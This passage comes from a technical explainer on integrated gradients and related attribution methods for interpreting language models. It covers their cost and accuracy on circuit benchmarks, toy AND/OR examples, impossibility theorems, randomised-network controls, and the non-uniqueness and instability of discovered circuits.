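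The table also supports the earlier claim that conductance and the hybrid agree, but only on average. On addition with Llama, the hybrid scored 0.48 and conductance 0.26, while on the recipient task the hybrid scored 0.39 and conductance 0.62.

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

For nodes, averaging gradients clearly improves on a single gradient at the actual prompt. The gain depends on using enough steps, since the CPR rises from 0.82 to 1.30 between five and ten steps and then levels off. For edges, ten steps raise the CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61. The five steps that Hanna and colleagues chose for edges may therefore be too few for nodes.

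IG does slightly better than the patching it was meant to approximate. On the benchmark's public test set, ranking nodes by the effect of patching each one into the actual prompt took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task and gave an average CPR about 0.15 lower than ten-step IG. Patching in the opposite direction did no better than random scores. IG's advantage is plausible because patching units one at a time can miss backups and units that work only together, while IG changes many units at once.

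Researchers with many prompts can avoid most of IG's computation. Expected gradients computes one gradient per prompt pair, at a random point between the two prompts. Over hundreds of pairs, these points cover the whole path, and the method matches ten-step IG on nodes and EAP-IG on edges. Matryoshka attribution needs only 500 backward passes to rank nodes and 5,000 to rank edges, but researchers have to tune its learning rate and, for neurons, an optimiser setting as well.

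IG is still practical for a single prompt pair. It produces scores for that pair with ten gradient computations and no training, whereas Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset. RelP and AttnLRP need even less compute, but RelP's results vary so much between neurons and larger units that its ranking must be checked by ablation. IG's ranking must be checked the same way, because the best variant and number of steps also differ between tasks.

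## What attribution scores can and cannot show about mechanisms

A high IG score for a head in layer 20 on the Tokyo prompt does not establish that the model answers "Japan" because this head fetches the country. That explanation requires three things, none of which a correctly computed score guarantees: the head must affect the answer, the effect must come from fetching the country and not from some other function, and the fetching must be one step of a procedure that the model follows.

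### From a score to a causal effect

Take two hidden units that are both 0 at the baseline and 1 on the actual prompt. One network combines them like a logical AND, and another like a logical OR:

$$F_{\text{AND}} = h_1h_2, \qquad F_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2).$$

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1. At the point $\alpha$ on the straight path, the slope with respect to $h_1$ is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR. Both average to 1/2, so IG gives every unit 1/2 in both networks. Interventions give very different results:

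| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output after resetting one unit to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output after raising one unit from the baseline to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each unit of the AND network is necessary for the output but not sufficient, and each unit of the OR network is sufficient but not necessary. In both cases the IG score is the average of the two effects, which is why it can't tell the networks apart. (This is true of any function of two units that is linear in each of them separately.)

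A single gradient at the actual prompt, multiplied by the unit's change, gives 1 for each AND unit and 0 for each OR unit, so it predicts the ablation results exactly. Averaging the gradients makes the prediction worse here, but it gives credit to the two OR units, which together produced the output. A researcher looking for everything that contributed would want to find both.

Redundancy of this kind seems common in neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and treats it as a main reason why ablations can fail to change a model's output. A unit can therefore have a high IG score even when ablating it doesn't change the output. The natural next step is to ablate the unit together with other high-scoring units, or to patch its activation into the counterfactual run, where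 it should have an effect by itself if it is enough to produce the behaviour.

Backup units that stay inactive on the prompt are harder to find. Let $x$ be an input that goes from 0 to 1, and let

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x(1 - h_1), \qquad F = h_1 + h_2.$$

On the actual prompt, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and the output is 1. Resetting $h_1$ to 0 raises $h_2$ to 1, and the output doesn't change. IG over activations and the hybrid both give $h_2$ a score of 0, because its activation is 0 both at the baseline and on the prompt. That score is correct for this prompt, but a researcher who examines only high-scoring units will miss $h_2$, which explains why resetting $h_1$ didn't change the output.

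### What interaction scores add

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended IG to pairs of variables with a method called Integrated Hessians. It applies IG twice. The IG score of one unit is itself a function of the activations, so a second round of IG can divide that score among all the units. For two different units $i$ and $j$, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (h_i - h'_i)(h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(h' + \alpha\beta(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

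The second derivative measures how much the slope for one unit depends on the other. It is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4. For comparison, the table includes a network that averages the two units:

| | AND | Average | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG score of $h_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Part due to $h_1$ alone | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Part due to the interaction with $h_2$ | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

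A positive interaction means that the units depend on each other, and a negative one means that they can partly replace each other. In these three networks, adding twice the interaction to the IG score gives the correct ablation effects of 1, 1/2 and 0.

This rule fails with more backups. If any one of three units is enough on its own, each has an IG score of 1/3 and an interaction of −5/36 with each of the others. The rule then predicts that ablating one of them has an effect of −2/9, but the true effect is 0, because pairwise scores can't fully describe a group of three.

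One feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons at each position, which makes about 20 million pairs, so in practice a researcher would compute interactions only among units that already look important. The method also needs smooth activation functions, such as GELU or SiLU, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

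Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more general argument against inferring effects from scores in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that any attribution method satisfying completeness and linearity, including IG and the Shapley value, can be no better than guessing at how a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether raising one variable would raise the output.

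Two functions can have the same IG score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. Function A rises linearly from 0 to 1. Function B rises linearly from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls linearly to 1. By completeness, IG gives the variable a score of 1 in both cases, yet a small increase at the input raises A and lowers B. The plain gradient at the input distinguishes them, since it is 1/2 for A and −1 for B.

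To state the result in general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model near the input. The test may use only the attribution scores. Its specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

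$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the scores can beat it. There are two assumptions:

- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

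The proof relies on the second assumption, which makes it possible to adjust the model's behaviour further from the input until the score takes any chosen value, whatever the model does near the input.

Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't imply that the scores for a particular trained model are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. They state that for the functions $ax^n - x$ with a randomly drawn $a$, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their printed condition on the baseline doesn't seem to guarantee this. With $n = 2$, baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 both meet the condition, but the sign is wrong about 31% of the time with −0.8 and only about 2% of the time with 0.8, which is closer to the input.

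Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could show if raising a variable would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the variable at all. They determined the correct answers by moving each variable by up to 10% of its range. IG performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

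None of the models was a transformer, and the questions were about small changes. Circuit researchers usually ask what happens when a unit moves all the way to its baseline value, which the theorem doesn't cover because it requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. This gap is one argument for counterfactual baselines, since the score and the patch then refer to the same two prompts. Such baselines don't remove the problem, as the AND and OR networks show. Even so, IG's rankings of heads and layers clearly beat random ones on circuit benchmarks.

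Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then query the model directly. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 model runs. The equivalent inside a transformer is to patch or ablate the unit being studied.

### From an effect to a role

Even if an ablation confirms that a neuron at "Tokyo" raises the "Japan" logit, it does not show whether the neuron encodes that the city is in Japan or promotes country names in general. The same ambiguity applies to the knowledge neurons.

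A claim about the neuron's role therefore has to predict something beyond the observation that suggested it. If the neuron encodes "in Japan", it should also be active at "Osaka" and inactive at "Paris". Raising its activation on the Paris prompt should move the answer towards "Japan" and not towards "China". On a question about the local currency, the neuron should help produce "yen".

The Dallas experiment by Arora and colleagues is a good example of such a test, and it also shows how loose the initial labels can be. The group of neurons they called "Dallas" included one whose automatic description was mainly about Houston, and the group "say Austin" included one for words ending in "un". The labels alone would be weak evidence, but the switch to other states' capitals after suppressing the "Texas" group is strong evidence, because general damage would be unlikely to produce it. Suppressing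 the "state" group had no such effect, so its role remains unconfirmed.

Arora and colleagues still had some freedom in this test, because they multiplied each group's activations by a number they chose between −4 and 4 and showed the result for one choice. A stricter version would fix the multiplier in advance and apply the same change to other groups of equal size and activation.

### The choice of units

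A role also has to belong to some unit, and IG doesn't tell us which units to use. Take the AND network again and describe its hidden layer by two new coordinates, which are the old axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_1h_2 = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2}.$$

On the actual prompt, $u$ is $\sqrt2$ and $v$ is 0, so IG gives $u$ a score of 1 and $v$ a score of 0. The network's output is the same in both coordinate systems, but IG now assigns all the credit to one unit instead of splitting it equally between two.

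A researcher can always choose axes for a layer's activations that put the whole attribution score on one coordinate. If the first axis points along the change in the activation vector between the baseline and the prompt, all the other coordinates have the same value at both ends, so they score 0 and the first coordinate gets the whole score. A small set of high-scoring units on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the model works in a simple way, unless the researcher fixes the units in advance and the small set keeps working on new prompts.

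FF neurons are easier to justify as natural units than most other candidates. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes at that point would change what the layer computes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The layer's output and the residual stream have this property to a lesser degree, and Arora and colleagues give this as the reason their circuits were much smaller when built from neurons. They also found that the IG scores of neurons were more spread out and had more extreme values, so a few neurons account for more of the total.

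This is a good reason to prefer neurons to output coordinates, but it doesn't establish that each neuron has a single meaning. Learned features are another possible set of axes. Neurons and learned features can both give small, faithful circuits for the same behaviour, and the attribution scores aren't evidence for one description over the other.

### Randomised networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research needs a similar check. If a method gives a convincing explanation of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, then its explanation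 of a trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned, even if it is convincing.

Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps, which show a score for each pixel, can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised. With IG, a black baseline explains part of this, because black pixels then score 0 whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore leave its outline in the map even if the network can't recognise digits.

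Whether this counts against the method is open to dispute. A critic can say that a map can't explain what the model has learned if it hardly depends on that learning. A defender can reply that a random network also computes an output from those pixels, that IG correctly divides this output among them, and that the mistake is to judge a map by whether it looks sensible.

The defence seems right about credit, but if correct scores for a random network look like an explanation, then looking like one is not evidence of a learned mechanism. A researcher could learn more from a numerical comparison, by checking whether the top ten heads account for more of the total attribution in the trained model than in a randomised one, and whether ablating them does more damage. The knowledge-neuron procedure would benefit from the same control, because it adjusts its threshold until each fact has a few neurons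 and so might return a similar number for a random BERT.

Randomising all the weights is a coarse control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others: randomising a single block, applying a random rotation to a representation, or using a checkpoint from early in training. A result that persists after randomising the FF layers, for example, can't be due to facts stored in them. The paper reports that a test of this kind removed some false discoveries made with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, but it calls passing such a test a low bar.

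### From roles to an algorithm

Consider two networks that multiply two numbers. One has a hidden unit that computes the product directly. The other adds and subtracts the numbers, squares the results and takes the difference:

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}.$$

For the input $(3, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, both networks output 3, and IG gives each input a score of 1.5 in both. The scores must match because IG satisfies implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property because training can end with either of two sets of weights for the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which set results. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without this property, attributions might carry information about the model's architecture.

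The axiom is sensible for finding which words led to a prediction, but it removes the information needed to explain how the model computes. Input scores, however accurate, cannot show whether a model multiplies directly or uses the method with squares.

IG applied to internal activations can distinguish the two networks. In the first, the product unit gets a score of 3. In the second, the two squared terms are 4 and 1, and they get scores of 4 and −1. But IG still treats everything above the chosen layer as a single function, so the scores for layer 10 would be the same for any two models that agree up to layer 10 and compute the same function of its activations, even if their later layers do so by different steps.

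The scores 4 and −1 don't show that the units compute squares either. A unit that looked up the number 4 in a table would get the same score. To find the algorithm, a researcher has to vary the inputs, find a rule that predicts each unit's activation, and test whether changing the activation has the effect the rule implies.

### Many algorithms for one small network

Even a thorough search along these lines may not produce a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to examine every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways:

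1. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each.
2. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might run. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 places or assignments that passed perfectly, including some for both algorithms.

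Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. The definition doesn't require a circuit to be minimal, so one perfect circuit can contain another. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from slight noise, so it is easy to find gates that fit. A language model has far more possible inputs on which a wrong explanation can fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks have fewer alternative explanations.

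Still, two different algorithms passed the strict causal test used in the second search. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that results for toy networks may not apply to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

IG does not solve this problem. Ranking the units of the XOR network by their IG scores would lead to one circuit, but which circuit would depend on the baseline, the path and the variant of IG. Finding one circuit this way doesn't show that it is the only one that fits the model.

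Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond. One is to set stricter criteria for an explanation, such as circuit completeness, which requires it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit helps less, since simplicity didn't identify a unique circuit in their experiments. The other way is to accept several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour and lets us control it. That may be enough for correcting a model's errors, but not for claiming that the model follows one particular series of steps.

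### Circuits that change with the data

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but one can check whether repeated searches return the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this for EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were naming the recipient, choosing a later year and making verbs agree with their subjects. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each.

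The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was about 0.8 with fresh datasets or reworded prompts. This is surprising, because one would expect new prompts to change the circuits at least as much. The averages may not be comparable, though, because the rewording test left out verb agreement.

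The method's settings affected the circuits more than the sample did. On the recipient task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants found circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. But all seven settings gave poor circuits, with at most 12 edges and answers that differed from the full model's on at least 69% of the prompts. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

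Part of the variation comes from the prompts themselves. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge exactly by patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP it was often larger than the mean. Averaging still helps. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. The remaining error matters mainly for edges close to the cut-off, where it can change whether an edge is included in the circuit. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in mechanism, since Franco and colleagues found different circuits for prompts with different name orders.

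Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from the non-uniqueness in the XOR network. Noisy data can make a search unstable even if only one circuit is right, and a stable search can return the same circuit every time even though others fit equally well. They recommend reporting the average overlap between the circuits found across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise varying the counterfactual prompts, because the circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise used to create those prompts.

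### Matching the claim to the test

Researchers can accept most of these objections and still use attribution scores. It may be impossible to know whether the model has a single true algorithm, but patching can determine whether a particular head carries the difference between Tokyo and Paris to the last position. Researchers can use the scores only to form hypotheses, as Nanda recommended for attribution patching, and get their evidence from the interventions that follow. They can also test a random sample of low-scoring units to look for ones whose scores are wrongly low.

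The table sets out what IG contributes to each kind of claim about a unit or circuit, and which test the claim still needs:

| Claim | What IG gives | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: the unit accounts for 3 of the 9 points by which the logit rose | A direct answer for one baseline, path and target, provided that the variant is complete | Check the sum and the number of steps, and repeat with other reasonable baselines |
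| Necessity: without the unit, the model would not answer "Japan" | A candidate, since redundant units can score high and necessary ones can score 0 | Ablate the unit on the actual prompt, alone and together with possible backups |
| Sufficiency: the unit is enough to produce "Japan" | A candidate, since units that work only together can score high | Patch the unit into the counterfactual run, or ablate everything outside the circuit |
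| Role: the unit encodes that the city is in Japan | Where to look, but not what the activation represents | Predict the unit's activation and the effect of changing it on new prompts, and compare with matched units and randomised networks |
| Algorithm: the model finds the country first and then copies it to the last position | A list of units and perhaps edges, with no account of what they compute | State the steps in advance, swap intermediate values between prompts, test rival algorithms the same way, and repeat on resampled data |
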